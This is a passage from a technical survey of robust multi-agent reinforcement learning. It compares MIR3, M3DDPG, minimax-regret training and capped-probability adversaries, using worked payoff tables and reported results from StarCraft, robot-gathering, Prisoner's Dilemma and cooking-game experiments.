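The paper found a similar limit in one StarCraft task. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary performance, but above that value both collapsed. The best setting did not reduce ordinary performance, much like the small teammate perturbations that Li and colleagues describe.

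The experimenters also tested MIR3 with continuous actions, on a task where ten robots have to gather in one place. They trained each method five times, froze the teams and trained new adversaries to control one robot. In simulation, MIR3 was more robust than the other methods without losing ordinary performance. When they transferred the policies to real robots in a two-metre arena, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's.

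The real-robot test also gives M3DDPG some support. The robots trained with MADDPG failed to gather, while those trained with M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE did much better, although the adversary still misled one or more of them. M3DDPG's improvement is hard to attribute to preparation for large deviations, because its step size was only a hundredth of the exploration noise. Regularisation is a more likely explanation, if the difference isn't due to chance.

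In this task, a training epoch took 0.61 seconds with MADDPG, 0.63 with MIR3, 2.16 with M3DDPG and 2.82 with ROMAX. ROMAX took 4.6 times as long as MADDPG, whereas Sun and colleagues had measured a factor of only 1.08.

MIR3's theoretical support is weaker than its experimental results. The paper proves that its objective is a lower bound on a mixture of ordinary and attacked performance, but the proof assumes that histories are uniformly distributed when averaged over all possible attacks, which the paper acknowledges may not hold. The proof also requires that the logarithm of an action's probability is never positive. This holds for discrete actions, but a probability density over continuous actions can exceed 1, so the proof doesn't cover the robot task. The paper adds that ordinary max-min training may work better when there are only a few possible threats.

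### Judging an agent by what was achievable

Another approach keeps the adversary but changes what it tries to maximise. An agent's regret with a given partner is the best return that any policy could earn with that partner, minus the agent's own return. If $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ with partner $\sigma$, minimax regret solves

$$\min_\pi \max_\sigma\Big[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)\Big].$$

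In the joint task, an agent that works alone has a regret of 7 if its partner would have contributed, while an agent that contributes has a regret of only 3 if its partner doesn't. An agent that randomises between the two can reduce its worst-case expected regret below 3.

| Choice | Return if partner contributes | Return if partner doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo task | 3 | 3 | 7 |
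| Joint task | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Joint task 70% of the time | 7.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Minimax regret thus preserves most of the benefit of cooperation, but the guaranteed return falls from 3 to 0.9.

The same thing happens with small continuous perturbations. In the earlier effort game, where $Q = 2a_1a_2 - a_1^2$ and the partner normally contributes 0.3, M3DDPG with a radius of 0.1 trains the learner to contribute only 0.2. The best reply to any $a_2$ earns $a_2^2$, so the regret is $(a_1-a_2)^2$. If the partner's effort can range from 0.2 to 0.4, $a_1 = 0.3$ minimizes the largest regret, and this is also the best reply to the partner's normal effort.

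In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) compare adversaries that minimise return with adversaries that maximise regret, for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They warn that a return-minimising adversary may keep choosing a partner with whom every policy fails, which teaches the learner nothing. Regret with such a partner is always zero, so a regret-maximising adversary ignores it.

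The first test was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players score 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Against the nine training partners, the policy trained for the worst case averaged 7.69, with a minimum of 3.00. A policy trained on an even mixture of partners averaged 8.54, with a minimum of 2.00. The minimax regret policy fell between them, with an average of 8.23 and a minimum of 2.26.

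The worst-case policy mostly defected. Its training had focused on a partner that always defects, so it never learned how to respond to a cooperative one. The worst-case objective does leave room for cooperation, since an agent that defects first and meets a cooperator has already earned 5 and can try cooperating in the second round while still beating the guarantee of 3. But the agent gets no extra reward under that objective for learning to do so.

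The second test was a cooking game in which two players prepare soup together. The table gives the scores with unseen partners, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Average return | Return with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
| Even mixture of partners | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |

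Worst-case training had the highest average here, so preparing for difficult partners did not reduce average performance. One reason may be that the adversary could only choose among partners that had learned to cook, and couldn't create one that sabotaged the team. Concentrating on difficult partners probably also made learning more effective. The worst-case policy averaged 266.9 on the training partners, compared with 209.7 for the policy trained on an even mixture of them, even though the second policy was trained to maximise exactly that average.

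Villin and colleagues used discrete actions in both of their tests. A continuous version of their method for M3DDPG's critic would need a second inner search to find the learner's best reply to each perturbed action. *ROTATE* (2025) also minimises regret. It trains the learner with teammates that maximise regret but must remain competent, which again rules out pure sabotage.

Minimax regret can also be too cautious if the largest regret comes from a very unlikely situation. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (July 2026) proposed limiting how much probability the adversary can put on rare cases. They study teams searching for a hidden flag, so the uncertainty is about the flag's location rather than a partner's loyalty, and the moves are discrete steps on a graph. In a constructed example with three cases, one of them rare, they capped the rare case's probability at 0.15. Minimising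 regret instead of maximising the worst-case payoff raised the average payoff over the permitted probabilities from 0.696 to 0.735, but lowered the worst-case payoff from 0.627 to 0.435.

The same kind of cap would change the choice in the joint task. If the partner fails with probability at most 0.15, the joint task is worth at least 8.5, so even an agent that maximises its worst-case payoff contributes.

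### When the full worst case makes sense

Each of these alternatives requires something a designer may not have. Friend-or-Foe training requires reliable friends, beliefs need enough time to become accurate, and setting a cap on rare failures requires a rough estimate of how likely they are. A designer who sends out ten robots may not know which ones will break down or be taken over by an attacker, and there are 1,023 possible sets of hostile robots.

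Assuming that all co-agents are hostile covers every set of co-agents that might fail, because a hostile controller could always choose an agent's normal actions. A policy that guarantees a return of 3 when all co-agents are hostile therefore guarantees at least 3 whichever ones fail.

That guarantee is worth a lower average return when a low return is disastrous. Villin and colleagues give the example of surgery, where avoiding casualties matters more than the average result. If a robot needs at least 2 points to avoid running out of power, it should choose the solo task even when its partner would contribute to the joint task 95% of the time, unless the designer can accept losing one robot in twenty.

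M3DDPG doesn't provide this guarantee. Its small perturbation radius lets teams keep cooperating, but it also leaves them unprepared for a teammate that works entirely against them.
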